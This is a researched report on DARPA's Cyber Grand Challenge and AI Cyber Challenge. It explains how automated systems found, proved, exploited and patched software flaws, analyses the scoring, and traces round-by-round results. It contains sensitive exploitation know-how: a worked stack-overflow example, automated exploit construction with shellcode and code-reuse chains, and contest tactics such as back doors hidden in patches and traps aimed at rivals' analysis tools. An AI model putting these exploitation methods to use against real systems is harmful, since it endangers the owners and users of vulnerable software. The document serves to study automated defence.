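# DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge and AI Cyber Challenge as evidence on machine-speed attack and defense

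## The steps between finding a flaw and protecting every machine

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has twice offered millions of dollars in prizes for machines that repair software without human help. It announced the first contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, in 2013 and held the final in Las Vegas in August 2016. The second, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), ran from August 2023 to August 2025. Entrants in both built cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find flaws in other programs, prove that the flaws are real and write the repairs. The results bear on whether automated defenders can repair software everywhere as fast as automated attackers can break into it.

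A fix protects a machine only after somebody installs it there, and many steps come before that. Following a single flaw shows these steps.

### One flaw, from both sides

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something it should not. One of the oldest kinds is the buffer overflow. Suppose a server written in the language C takes a visitor's name from a network message and copies it into a space of 16 bytes:

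```c
int read_name(const char *msg, size_t n) {
    char name[16];
    memcpy(name, msg, n);
    return greet(name, n);
}
```

Here `n` is the length of the message, and the sender chooses it. Nothing in C checks that `n` bytes will fit. If the message is 200 bytes long, the copy runs past the end of `name` and overwrites whatever lies next in memory, which often includes the address from which the program will continue when this function ends. A sender who picks those bytes with care can pick what the program does next. The repair is one line, just before the copy:

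```c
    if (n > sizeof name) return -1;
```

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the main study of the second contest, describes boundary checks of this sort as textbook repairs. Textbook flaws can still do great damage. Heartbleed, a missing length check in a widely used encryption library, went undetected for nearly two and a half years, until 2014. By then it had exposed an estimated half million secure servers, according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016).

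Once defenders have found a suspicious line, they need to prove that it matters by producing a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that demonstrates the flaw. For `read_name`, a 200-byte message will usually do, because the program crashes when it tries to continue from a nonsense address. A crash of this kind was enough in the 2025 final, but the rules in 2016 were stricter. According to *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), a PoV in that final had to either crash the program with particular values, agreed beforehand, in two of the processor's registers, or leak four consecutive bytes from a page of secret data. The first stood in for an attacker running his own code, and the second for theft.

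The next steps are to write a patch, which is a change to the program that removes the vulnerability, and to test it. The new line has to stop the 200-byte message, and the server must still greet everyone else. A program that does nothing is perfectly secure, as Price and colleagues point out, so both contests also checked that patched programs still worked.

In a real project, the change must then be accepted by a maintainer, the person who decides which changes enter the software. That decision can involve more than checking for crashes. For example, a visitor with a 20-letter name could get an error or a greeting cut off at 16 letters. Both versions stop the overflow, so a crash test cannot show which one the maintainer would prefer.

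An accepted patch must then be released, with some arrangement for who learns of the flaw and when. The usual practice today is coordinated disclosure, which *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes. The discoverer contacts an intermediary, the intermediary works with the software's vendor, and the vendor gets a fixed period to release a patch before the details become public. A real flaw is called a zero-day until the maintainers learn of it.

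All of this work produces one repaired version of the program. The machines that run the software are still as vulnerable as before. Each organization that owns some of them has to go through its own patching process, which Missouri Office of Administration's *Enterprise Patch Management* describes as identifying, prioritizing, acquiring, installing and verifying patches. Many organizations cannot keep up, according to guidance from the US standards institute NIST quoted in HealthITSecurity's *NIST Highlights Enterprise Patch Management in Latest Guidance*.

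The attacker has fewer steps than the defender. He finds the flaw or learns of it from someone else, builds an exploit, and reaches machines that are still vulnerable. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as data or control. Building one for `read_name` takes more work than crashing it, because the overflowing bytes must contain an address that leads somewhere useful, and modern systems randomize their memory layout to make such addresses hard to guess. But the attacker doesn't need a maintainer's approval or a server that still works afterwards.

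An attacker also does not have to find the flaw himself, because he may learn of it from the defender's release. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) gives the dates for one flaw in Apache James, a mail server. The fixed version appeared in a public software repository on October 19, 2017, the announcement followed late that evening, and another copy of the release went up on GitHub the next morning. The fix came before the disclosure in 268 of the 312 cases in the study, about 86%. In those cases, attackers working from the announcement were in a race with owners installing the update.

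### How machines find flaws

Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. A fuzzer would break `read_name` almost at once, since any long message makes it fail. Most fuzzers start from sample inputs, called seeds, and alter them repeatedly, keeping the altered versions that reach new parts of the code. The choice of seeds matters because many samples exercise the same code. *The Cyber Grand Challenge* (Musca, 2016) describes research on this problem by members of the winning 2016 team, whose preferred method looked for the smallest set of sample files that together covered the most code. Fuzzing works poorly when triggering a flaw requires meeting a narrow condition, such as a correct checksum, that random changes almost never satisfy.

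Symbolic execution treats inputs as unknowns and solves for values that reach a chosen part of a program. For `read_name`, it would treat `n` as an unknown, solve for a value that makes the copy overrun 16 bytes, and find 17. It can handle narrow conditions like this without much difficulty, but a program can have too many paths to follow. Musca reproduces a short example in which a loop examines 100 characters, counts how many are the letter b, and fails if the count is exactly 75. The program branches at each character, so there are 2<sup>100</sup> paths, a number with 31 digits. The 2016 winners' published remedy was to follow single paths where they could and to summarize a branching stretch of code as one formula. They also combined symbolic execution with fuzzing. Their symbolic executor was slow but could get deep into a program, and it passed promising stretches of code to the fuzzer,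 which was fast.

The 2016 teams did not have language models. In the 2025 final, six of the seven teams used them to produce seeds for fuzzers, and Zhang and colleagues report that all six had the model write a Python script that generated the input instead of writing the input directly. A model can work out from source code what a valid PDF or spreadsheet must contain, so it can produce usable files where random changes would produce only garbage. It can handle conditions that involve compression or unusual text encodings. Given a recent change to a program, it can also target the altered lines directly and construct an input that triggers a flaw there. Long exact calculations remained difficult. Neither the 2025 systems nor plain fuzzing solved a challenge that required encrypting data and then re-encoding it.

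Models also changed the repair step. A typical 2025 system gave a model the crash report and access to the code, had it draft a patch, rebuilt the program, ran the PoV again, and repeated these steps if anything failed.

### DARPA's case for automation

DARPA's case for automating defense in 2013 was mostly about time, rather than the familiar argument that an attacker needs one flaw while the defender has to close them all. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* argued that between the first bug report and the wide deployment of a patch, attackers race against analysts who must assess the flaw, fix it, test the fix and deploy it by hand, which can take months. Systems that did all this at machine speed "may someday overturn today's attacker-dominated status quo."

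DARPA's figures for this delay vary widely because they cover different parts of the process. In the October 2013 announcement (DARPA, 2013), program manager Mike Walker said that patching a newly discovered flaw took days, and he hoped to go from "zero-day to zero-second." The formal notice that December, DARPA's *Announcement of Competition under the America COMPETES Act* (2013), put the time for skilled analysis of one problem at weeks or months. By July 2016, Walker was citing a delay of about a year (Pellerin, 2016). Intruders could exploit an unknown flaw for an average of 312 days before anyone noticed, and vendors then took a median of 24 days to patch it. He wanted to cut the whole timeline to minutes or seconds.

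Most of that year passes before the flaw is discovered, and automated bug-finding should help most there. The count stops when the vendor has a patch, so it excludes the time needed to distribute the patch to users. Walker had included distribution two years earlier in DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Announces 1st Group of Teams* (2014), where he described experts who "distribute those correctives to users everywhere". A machine that writes a patch in seconds does not by itself shorten distribution.

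David Brumley, who led the winning 2016 team, thought automation would favor the defender. If computers could find vulnerabilities automatically, he wrote in ForAllSecure's *Why CGC Matters to Me*, then "the good guys could fix them first." Musca was less sure, noting that a system able to find and patch a flaw is also useful for exploiting it, that companies do not always issue patches promptly, and that users do not always apply them. Brumley's argument looks strongest for unreleased software, because the defender can search it before any attacker has a copy and no installed copies need updating. Once software is in use, both sides can search it at the same speed, and the defender still has to issue a patch and get users to apply it.

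### The two contests

More than 100 teams entered the Cyber Grand Challenge, according to DARPA's *CGC*, and seven reached the final on August 4, 2016. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won $2 million. Xandra, from the team TECHx, won $1 million for second place, and Mechanical Phish, from the Santa Barbara team Shellphish, won $750,000 for third. The systems played capture the flag, a hacking game in which each side defends its own copies of some programs while attacking everyone else's. The organizers wrote the programs for the contest and supplied them in compiled form, without source code. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA had also made for the contest and had kept incompatible with all other software. DARPA had said at the start that the first such systems would be unable to defend working networks or compete seriously with human experts.

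The AI Cyber Challenge began in August 2023 with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners. It drew 42 entrants. A semifinal in August 2024 cut them to seven, each of which received $2 million (DARPA, 2024). Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the final in August 2025 and received $4 million. Trail of Bits won $3 million and Theori $1.5 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA (2023) had earlier set aside up to seven prizes of $1 million for small businesses, which brought the total to up to $29.5 million. This time the systems worked on the source code of real open-source projects in C and Java. Most of the flaws were seeded vulnerabilities, which the organizers had inserted on purpose. DARPA (2025) said it hoped for a future in which vulnerabilities "are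 patched nearly as quickly as they're found."

### Which steps each contest tested

| Step | 2016 final | 2025 final |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Yes, in small compiled programs | Yes, in real projects' source code |
| Prove it | Control of the program or a leaked secret | A triggered fault, usually a crash |
| Write a patch | Yes, as a replacement program | Yes, as a change to source code |
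| Test the patch | Yes, for function and speed | Yes, for function |
| Win a maintainer's acceptance | No | No |
| Release to the public | No | No |
| Install | Yes, on the contest network | No |
| Attack opponents | Yes | No |

Teams in the 2016 contest actually installed their fixes, but this was very easy. Each team had its own copy of each program, so it had to install a fix in only one place. Under the rules that Price and colleagues describe, the new version started running one round later, after about five minutes, and the team scored nothing for that service in the meantime. Nobody owned the machines or had a reason to refuse a fix. Real networks often contain a fragile server that nobody dares to disturb, as Brookings' *Cyber Grand Challenge contrasts today's cybersecurity risks* noted, and even routine scans are forbidden on some networks.

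The flaws seeded for the 2025 final existed only in the contest's copies of the code, so no maintainer had to judge the patches for them and no user needed to install them. The systems also found real zero-days, which were disclosed in the usual way after the final. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organizers and two partner groups wrote privately to each project with PoVs and advice on repair, and withheld the details until a fix was out or 90 days had passed. That work was still going on when the study appeared in 2026.

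The contests also differed in how hard anyone tried to break a patch. The 2025 organizers ran each patch against the PoVs from all the teams. This is a fair test, but the teams had found those inputs in the unpatched program. In 2016, a rival could download the patched program, look for what the patch had missed, and exploit it in a later round. Zhang and colleagues list that kind of contest among ideas for a future competition.

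## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge: rules, machines and results

### The contest computer

A program uses system calls to ask its operating system to do things such as open a file or send a message. A tool that analyzes a program needs a model of what each call does. Linux has more than 300 system calls. DECREE, the contest's operating system, had only seven, which let a program send data, receive data, wait for a connection to be ready, claim memory, release memory, get random bytes and stop. It had no file storage, so a program kept nothing from one run to the next. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) write in *Mechanical Phish* that this design spared the teams a lot of tedious engineering.

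Several groups wrote the 82 programs for the final, all network services in C or C++ that did jobs such as transferring files. DARPA wanted some of them to be too hard for any existing tool, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*, the contest's archive. Every program contained at least one memory-corruption flaw, like the overflow in `read_name`, that a network message could trigger. The competing systems had no source code, but their designers knew that every program was flawed, so no system had to judge whether a program had a flaw.

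DARPA gave each of the seven finalists 64 servers with a total of 1,280 processor cores, and an air gap kept the teams from accessing the machines during play. The final lasted a little over nine hours. It had 96 rounds, numbered 0 to 95, according to fuzyll's (2016) analysis of the raw data in *The Only Winning Move*, though some accounts give 95. Each round had 270 seconds of play, then at least 30 seconds for scoring. About 15 programs were in play at a time. During play, the organizers sent each program up to 1,050 tests of its normal functions and mixed rivals' attacks among them, so defenders had to work out which traffic was hostile.

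### The score

For each program in each round, a team earned

```
availability × security × evaluation × 100
```

with a maximum of 400 points.

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two marks, one for function and one for performance. The function mark depended on how many of the organizers' tests the program still passed. The performance mark depended on the program's worst overhead in memory, processor time, elapsed time or file size, with file-size overhead counted at a quarter of its value. The first 5% of overhead carried no penalty, and beyond that the mark fell steeply.

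A team's Security score was 2 if no rival proved a flaw in its copy of the program that round, and 1 otherwise. Its Evaluation score was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals against whom its PoV worked.

If a team's patched program has an availability of 0.95, nobody exploits it, and the team's PoV works against two of the six rivals, then evaluation is 1 + 2/6, or about 1.33. The team earns 0.95 × 2 × 1.33 × 100, or about 253 points. A team that does nothing earns 200 points for a program that nobody can exploit and 100 for one that somebody can.

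An untouched program could therefore score as well as a perfectly repaired one. In the June 2015 qualifying round, by contrast, the organizers ran their own PoVs against every entry, and a team that handed back the original program got nothing. Price and colleagues, who designed the scoring, dropped those reference PoVs for the final because they expected patched programs to keep changing, which would soon break PoVs written in advance. As a result, a flaw counted in the final only if one of the other six machines could exploit it.

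Availability was hard to measure on such small programs. One extra page of memory could reduce a tiny service's score to zero. Teams could also exploit the measurement of elapsed time. One team added an endless loop to its PoVs, so that after stealing the secret bytes they kept the victim's processor busy and slowed its other services. Price and colleagues did not determine whether this changed anyone's score.

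### Consensus evaluation

DARPA ran each PoV against the version of the program that the rival was using, patched or not. Under an arrangement it called consensus evaluation, it also let every team download each rival's patched program a round before that program went live. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) explains that this discouraged patches that relied only on secrecy, such as those that moved data in memory so that an existing exploit would miss. Teams could also record most of the network traffic, including attacks on themselves, and try to reuse the attacks they recorded.

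Despite this openness, Price and colleagues found no case in which a team exploited a flaw that another team's patch had accidentally introduced. Shellphish did not run its heavier analysis tools on rivals' programs because it feared they might contain traps, and it knew of no other team that did. Shellphish had put traps in its own programs, including a floating-point instruction that froze QEMU, an emulator that many analysis tools depend on. The organizers' live display also used QEMU, so the instruction froze the display on stage.

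Another team planted an obvious buffer overflow in most of its patched programs. The flawed code ran in common analysis tools but was unreachable on the contest hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. So some systems must have been studying patched programs after all, though not very deeply. Several teams, including Shellphish, hid back doors in their patches so that they could easily attack any rival who copied one, but nobody did. These tactics made sense in the contest, but no maintainer would knowingly accept such a patch.

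### How the machines found flaws

According to Team Shellphish, all seven systems used a free fuzzer called American Fuzzy Lop (AFL). AFL records which jumps between blocks of code an input causes and keeps the inputs that cause new ones. The teams differed in what they added to it.

Mechanical Phish paired AFL with a symbolic executor in a tool called Driller. AFL ran until it stopped making progress, usually at a check for a password or some exact value. Driller then traced each input that AFL had kept through the program. At every branch, it checked whether the other direction led to code that no input had reached. If so, it solved for an input that would go that way and passed it back to AFL to alter further. Driller followed only the paths taken by inputs AFL had kept, so the number of paths stayed manageable. Shellphish also made the random-number call return constant values during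 fuzzing, because otherwise the program could behave differently on the same input from one run to the next.

Mayhem's builders had expected symbolic execution to find most of the bugs. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, reports that fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution 33%. He warns that the two techniques searched together, and that each bug was credited only to the one that took the last step. Xandra, the runner-up, built by GrammaTech and the University of Virginia, relied on volume. It ran 210 groups of fuzzers that together performed 1.8 million fuzzing operations a second.

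### How they built exploits

Crashes did not count in the final, so the systems had to turn them into exploits. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues give an example much like `read_name`, in which a function copies a visitor's name into a space of 20 bytes. The fuzzer sends a longer name and the program crashes. Mechanical Phish then replays the crash, treating every input byte as an unknown, and finds that the four bytes after the first 20 have replaced the address from which the program will continue. It adds the conditions that the first 20 bytes must equal a short piece of attack code and the next four must equal the address where that code now sits. A constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of equations, produces the input.

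This method works only if the computer allows data to run as code. DECREE allowed this by default in the part of memory that holds such buffers, but most modern systems forbid it. Mechanical Phish had another method for rivals that had blocked this, which chained together fragments of the program's own code.

Some flaws leak secrets without crashing the program, so a separate tool tracked the secret data through the program and checked whether an attacker could work out four consecutive bytes from the output. Every PoV that Mechanical Phish used included its own constraint solver, because the contest set the required register values only when the PoV ran.

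Exploit building was much less reliable than bug finding. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced exploits for only 15. Team Shellphish blame part of the gap on a stray line of checking code that switched off exploitation for any service made of several cooperating programs, and part on scheduling faults that they never tracked down. A more basic limit was that Mechanical Phish could not arrange a program's memory before triggering a bug, as human attackers often do by using the program's other functions. It depended on the fuzzer happening to find a crash with everything already in place.

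### How they patched

Mechanical Phish hardened every program in the same general way instead of repairing individual flaws. Shellphish had planned flaw-specific patches but ran short of people and feared the penalty for replacing a program too often. The system's main defense scrambled each return address with a random number when a function started and unscrambled it when the function ended. Another defense blocked the program from sending any four consecutive bytes of the secret data.

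This kind of hardening would leave the overflow in `read_name`. The 200-byte message would still crash the program, but the attacker could no longer choose what code ran next. That satisfied the 2016 rules, but it would have failed in 2025, when a crash was enough to show that a patch didn't work. Much of what counted as patching in the 2016 scores therefore protected against exploitation but left the vulnerability in the code.

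The organizers had hoped teams would make small repairs to specific flaws, and they penalized slow and bulky programs partly for that reason. But they had also padded every program with a PDF file and a routine that checked it, so that measurements of the tiny programs would not be too sensitive, and teams learned to strip both out. Most programs were also unoptimized, so Mechanical Phish could speed them up. These savings offset the overhead of hardening, and Team Shellphish say that their patches often added no net overhead.

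Mayhem combined both approaches. It hardened a program first, and when it found a bug, it added a safety check to the code at that spot. It also began generating regression tests when it received a program. These were recorded examples of normal behavior that a changed version had to reproduce. Mayhem ran the tests on several candidate patches, measured speed and function, and picked the best. If every candidate had more than about 5% overhead, Mayhem might keep the original, flawed program unless it inferred an attack.

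Mechanical Phish tested its patches far less. It fed each patched program a few fixed strings, such as a single letter or a blank line, and checked only that nothing crashed. It patched 78 programs, but later had to withdraw 10 of those patches because they broke the program and 7 because they slowed it too much.

### The results

The table gives the official totals. It also shows how many programs each system exploited and how many times its attacks succeeded, as counted by Team Shellphish from the published data.

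| Team | System | Points | Programs exploited | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForAllSecure | Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 187 |
| TECHx | Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 214 |
| Shellphish | Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 402 |
| DeepRed | Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 265 |
| CodeJitsu | Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 392 |
| CSDS | Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 22 |
| Disekt | Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 210 |

A flawless system would have scored 568,800 by fuzyll's calculation, so the winner got about 47% of the maximum. The totals are close because every team earned the same basic points for programs that nobody exploited. Xandra came second although it exploited only four programs. Its strength was defense, and *Xandra*, the team's own paper, ranks the system first for security, second for availability and fourth for evaluation.

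The order below first place deserves little weight. In a program's first round, before anyone could have patched it, all seven teams were running identical copies and should have had identical availability. Their average availability ranged from 0.9985 for CSDS to 0.9824 for Shellphish. Team Shellphish calculate that swapping the luckiest and unluckiest teams would have changed the relative scores by about 3.2%. That is more than the gap between any two neighbors from second place to sixth, but Mayhem's lead was too large for it to change who won.

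The seven systems together proved vulnerabilities in 20 of the 82 programs. The organizers' scoring paper, the archive and a message from Chris Eagle, one of the organizers, quoted in *Re: DARPA CGC Recap* (Auto, 2017), all give the total as 82. *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017) gives it as 82 in its introduction and 87 a page later. Eagle adds that most of the proven flaws were stack overflows, the kind in `read_name`. In at least 5 of the 20 programs, the machines found a flaw that the program's authors had not intended. In Eagle's opinion, only one successful PoV made legitimate use of corruption in the heap, the memory that a program claims as it runs. Every program managed its heap with custom code that was new to the machines.

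In the 2015 qualifier, entrants found flaws in more than 99 of 131 programs, according to LegitBS's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). The lower figure in the final, 20 of 82, does not mean that the machines had become worse at finding bugs, because the programs were different, 28 teams took part in the qualifier, and the qualifier required only a crash. Mechanical Phish found about 40 exploitable crashes in the final, which suggests that many flaws there were found but never proved.

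When a machine did succeed, it could be very quick. Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round*, part of the official log, shows that DeepRed and TECHx had both proved a program called CROMU_00094 vulnerable by the round after it entered the game. A PoV ran in the round after its submission, so both systems must have found the flaw and built an exploit in roughly five minutes.

### How Mayhem won while broken

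Mayhem stopped working properly partway through the final, starting at about round 30 according to Tyler Nighswander in *CGC Wrapup Video* (2017). It made its last successful attack in round 49 and did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds because, fuzyll writes, it was taking too long to receive data. It had already built a lead, and had exploited 10 programs in the first 49 rounds, more than any rival.

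Mayhem kept most of that lead even though it had stalled. From round 81 to round 91 it earned exactly 2,700 points a round, the amount that fuzyll calculates for a system doing nothing. His figures for those 11 rounds add up to 29,700 points for Mayhem, 30,605 for Xandra and 29,107 for Mechanical Phish. Xandra and Mechanical Phish were attacking and patching at full speed, but they did only about as well as Mayhem. The main reason is that most programs never faced a working exploit, so a defender gained nothing by repairing them and could lose points for trying.

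### Programs modeled on historic flaws

DARPA included recreations of some famous flaws to see how the machines would have handled them. One was the flaw behind SQL Slammer, a worm that hit 75,000 systems in under ten minutes in 2003. Six of the seven systems patched it and six proved it, according to Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*. Six also patched the recreation of Heartbleed, but only one proved it. The systems did all of this in minutes. The press also gave much attention to CrackAddr, a puzzle about detecting one type of flaw. The puzzle had gone unsolved for about a decade, and Kerner's *DARPA's Machine Challenge Solves CrackAddr Puzzle* credits Mayhem with helping to solve it.

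General hardening probably explains much of the Heartbleed result. Heartbleed leaks memory without crashing anything, so it is hard for a fuzzer to detect. But a rule like Mechanical Phish's, which stops a program from sending out secret bytes, can block such a leak even if the defender hasn't found the missing length check. The rule works only if the defender knows in advance where the secrets are, and in the contest they were always at the same known addresses.

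Slammer is a better test of speed, and the machines did well on it. However, they worked with small copies of the vulnerable service, and each machine had only one copy to protect.

### Mayhem against human teams

DEF CON, the hacking conference that hosted the final, also holds its own capture-the-flag contest for human teams. LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) records that the contest's organizers adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge format that year so that the winning machine could play. Walker, DARPA's program manager, told DARPA (2016) that any finish by the machine other than last "would be shocking."

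Mayhem came last of the 15 teams, with 72,047 points. The team above it had 73,368, and the winners, Carnegie Mellon's PPP, had 113,555. Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. Brumley, who also mentored PPP, thought that people were better at deciding where to look and inventing new kinds of attack, while the machine was better at keeping exact track of details. At one point the humans suspected a line of code but could not exploit it, because that required tracking a very complicated program state. Mayhem built the exploit in a fraction of a second.

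Shellphish had also qualified for the human contest, and its members gave Mechanical Phish the inputs from their own use of each program. The system used these as seeds for its fuzzer and got much deeper into the programs than it could alone. It found more than half of the combined team's vulnerabilities. *Rise of the HaCRS* later tested the idea with helpers who had no security training. On 85 programs, the automated system found 36 bugs by itself and 56 with their help. The helpers understood what a program was for, such as how to play a game, and the 2016 machines mostly lacked this understanding.

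### What the simple setting made possible

Many Shellphish members thought DECREE's simplicity was the main reason the contest was possible with the technology of the time. It helped with patching as well as with finding flaws. Mechanical Phish patched a program by turning the whole compiled file back into editable instructions, changing them and reassembling the result. It had to guess which numbers in the file were addresses and which were plain data, and a wrong guess could break the program. The contest programs were small, mostly unoptimized and needed no outside libraries, so the guesses were usually right. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues did not think the method suited large real programs such as browsers, and doubted that anyone could make it fully safe.

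The contest was harder than ordinary defense in one respect, because the 2016 machines had to work without the source code that a software vendor has. With source, a vendor can make a repair like the one-line check in `read_name` without guessing about addresses. The contest also left out whole classes of flaw, since every seeded vulnerability involved memory corruption. No machine had to notice, for example, that a service let one user read another's files.

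The underlying methods did work on real software to some extent. Mayhem started as a university tool for ordinary compiled programs. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, by Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, describes how it was designed to report a bug only when it had a working exploit. Brumley writes that his group later ran Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux. It found 13,875 new bugs, and for 250 of them, under 2%, it produced an exploit that opened a command shell. Many of the other bugs may not have been exploitable by anyone.

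## Exploit against patch, round by round, in 2016

For about its last 30 rounds, Mayhem neither attacked nor patched, yet it kept pace with machines that did both. This could mean that patching at machine speed wasn't worthwhile. The 2016 final is the one public experiment in which autonomous attackers and defenders worked against each other, and the organizers published every team's moves, so this explanation can be checked.

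### The timing rule

An exploit ran in the round after a team submitted it, but a patch took one round longer. Team Shellphish explain that after a team submitted a patch, the organizers took its copy of the program offline for the next round and ran the new version in the round after that. An offline copy earned nothing, but rivals couldn't exploit it. Rounds lasted nearly six minutes on average, based on the start and end times in Lunge Technology's archive.

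Suppose a program enters play in round 10, and an attacker and a defender both finish their work on it during round 11. The exploit is ready to run in round 12, but the defender's copy is offline that round. In round 13 the exploit runs against the patched version, and if the patch works, the attacker never scores. A defender who was as fast as the attacker therefore avoided compromise but was offline for one round. That round scored lower than a compromise would have, because an offline copy earned 0 points and a compromised one still earned 100.

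A defender who starts patching only when the attack arrives in round 12 earns 100 points in that round, nothing in round 13, and the full 200 from round 14. The shortest possible time from a first compromise to a running patch was therefore about 12 minutes.

Price and colleagues wanted the outage to reflect how rarely real organizations tolerate downtime, and to stop teams from replacing programs over and over as a form of defense. Several teams told them afterwards that they had put off patching, or avoided patching the same program twice, because of the outage.

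A team could launch an exploit up to ten times a round against each rival's copy, with no penalty for failure. Some teams launched generic attacks whenever they lacked a working one, which made the real attacks harder to pick out of the traffic. One system guessed at the secret data and guessed right once. At least twice, it replaced a working exploit with a guess and stopped scoring.

### What a patch had to earn back

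Call a round "exploited" if at least one rival would exploit the unpatched program in it, and let *k* be the number of such rounds. Let *a* be the availability of the patched version. Leaving out any points from attacks, a team's earnings from one program over ten rounds are

```
never patch:           10 × 200 − 100 × k
patch at the start:     9 × 200 × a
```

Deploying a perfect patch yields 1,800 points, which beats leaving the program unpatched if it would otherwise be exploited in more than two rounds. If the patch lowers availability to 0.95, the score falls to 1,710 and the break-even point rises to about three rounds. The outage loses 200 points once, but the overhead lowers the score in every round the program stays in play.

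A team with a working exploit of its own had more to lose from an outage. If the exploit worked against all six rivals and nobody could exploit the team in return, the team earned up to 400 points a round from the program and would lose all of them in an outage.

The larger difficulty was that no team knew in advance which programs its rivals would manage to exploit. A team that patched all 82 programs lost at least 16,400 points. Only 20 of the programs were ever exploited, so patching everything gained points overall only if each of those 20 would otherwise have been exploited in more than about eight rounds. With availability at 0.95 over ten rounds, each patch lost the team 290 points, and the threshold rose to nearly 12 rounds. Team Shellphish understood that a program would stay in play for at least 10 rounds. According to Lunge Technology, the minimum was 15 and the average was about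 17.

### The opening rounds

For every round, the official log in Lunge Technology's archive lists which programs entered play, which ones a team proved vulnerable for the first time, and which copies the teams replaced. The log records a replacement in the round when the copy was offline, as the scores confirm. In round 2, the log lists nine replacements by Shellphish's machine, Mechanical Phish. Mechanical Phish earned 850 points that round from the 14 programs in play, while an idle machine would have earned 2,600.

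The table covers the first four programs that fell to an exploit.

| Program | Entered play | First proven vulnerable | Offline for replacement in round 2 | In round 3 | In round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROMU_00055 | Round 0 | Round 2, by Disekt, ForAllSecure and Shellphish | CodeJitsu, CSDS, TECHx | DeepRed, Shellphish | ForAllSecure |
| CROMU_00064 | Round 1 | Round 2, by DeepRed | None | DeepRed, Disekt, Shellphish, TECHx | CodeJitsu |
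| CROMU_00094 | Round 2 | Round 3, by DeepRed and TECHx | None | None | DeepRed, Disekt, TECHx |
| CROMU_00097 | Round 0 | Round 3, by ForAllSecure | CSDS, Shellphish, TECHx | CodeJitsu, DeepRed | CodeJitsu, ForAllSecure |

Three teams exploited CROMU_00055 in round 2, while three others had their copies offline for patching. Those three had submitted their patches in round 1, before any exploit in the contest had succeeded, so they can't have been reacting to one. CodeJitsu, one of the teams that patched, took none of the other nine opening programs offline in round 2, which suggests that its system had found the flaw itself. It avoided compromise but earned nothing from the program, while DeepRed, which had not patched, was compromised and still earned 100 points.

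Attackers exploited CROMU_00094 one round after it appeared, but the first patches started running only in round 5. Defenders did better on CROMU_00097, where three teams already had new versions running by the time ForAllSecure produced the first working exploit. Overall, the fastest patches arrived within a round or two of the fastest exploits.

Teams often patched their own copy of a program right after attacking it. DeepRed did so with CROMU_00064, and both DeepRed and TECHx did so with CROMU_00094. Later in the game, CodeJitsu and TECHx were the first to exploit KPRCA_00065, according to Lunge Technology, and in the next round both had their own copies offline. This order makes sense because a rival may well find the same exploit or copy it from the network traffic.

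Some machines were patching a service in the same round in which another machine first exploited it. Lunge Technology records that DeepRed and Disekt had CROMU_00096 offline in the round when ForAllSecure first exploited it, and that Disekt had NRFIN_00059 offline in the round when Shellphish first exploited it. Team Shellphish write that a team could not attack a service while its own copy was offline, but Lunge Technology lists CodeJitsu as proving a flaw in NRFIN_00063 and replacing its own copy in the same round. If that attack did run, it took points from the victims but gave CodeJitsu none, because the score was multiplied by availability, which was zero for CodeJitsu's copy.

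The log doesn't show whether a replacement was a real fix, general hardening, or a return to the original flawed program, which seriously limits it as evidence about repair. CSDS replaced CROMU_00055 in round 2, yet ForAllSecure took control of CSDS's copy in round 10 by overwriting a return address. An execution trace from Lunge Technology shows the same kind of overwrite on the same copy in round 24, this time to read secret data. CSDS's patch had caused an outage, and CSDS was still losing points on the program 22 rounds later. Repeated replacement also meant repeated outages. DeepRed replaced CROMU_00094 in round 4 and again much later in two consecutive rounds, according to Lunge Technology's entry for the second of those rounds.

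### An exchange between two machines

Most of the log consists of isolated moves, but in at least one case two machines seem to have responded to each other's moves several times. Wiens, who had helped make a two-hour video analysis of the final, described the exchange in *DARPA CGC Recap* (2017).

The exchange began with an ordinary stack overflow, like the one in `read_name`. The attacker's exploit ran its own code in the victim's memory to read the secret data, and it disguised the data's address so that the address would not appear in the network traffic. The defender submitted a patch in the shortest time the rules allowed. The patch left the overflow in place but stopped the program from running code placed on the stack, a general protection that this team applied to some of its programs.

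The attacker then rebuilt the exploit from fragments of the program's own code, which the new protection did not cover. But the rebuilt version no longer disguised the address of the secret data. The defender installed a network filter that blocked traffic containing the first few bytes of that address, and the attack stopped working.

Wiens judged that all four moves took less time than very good human attackers would need to get their first exploit working, at least under stress and with unfamiliar tools. He supported this with figures from a human contest the year before. He was cautious about the cause because the analysts could see only what the machines did. Some of the teams did not know why their own systems had acted as they did, because the systems kept too few logs or had too many parts. The machine may have deployed the patch and the filter in response to the attacks, or it may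 have been working through a fixed list that happened to match them.

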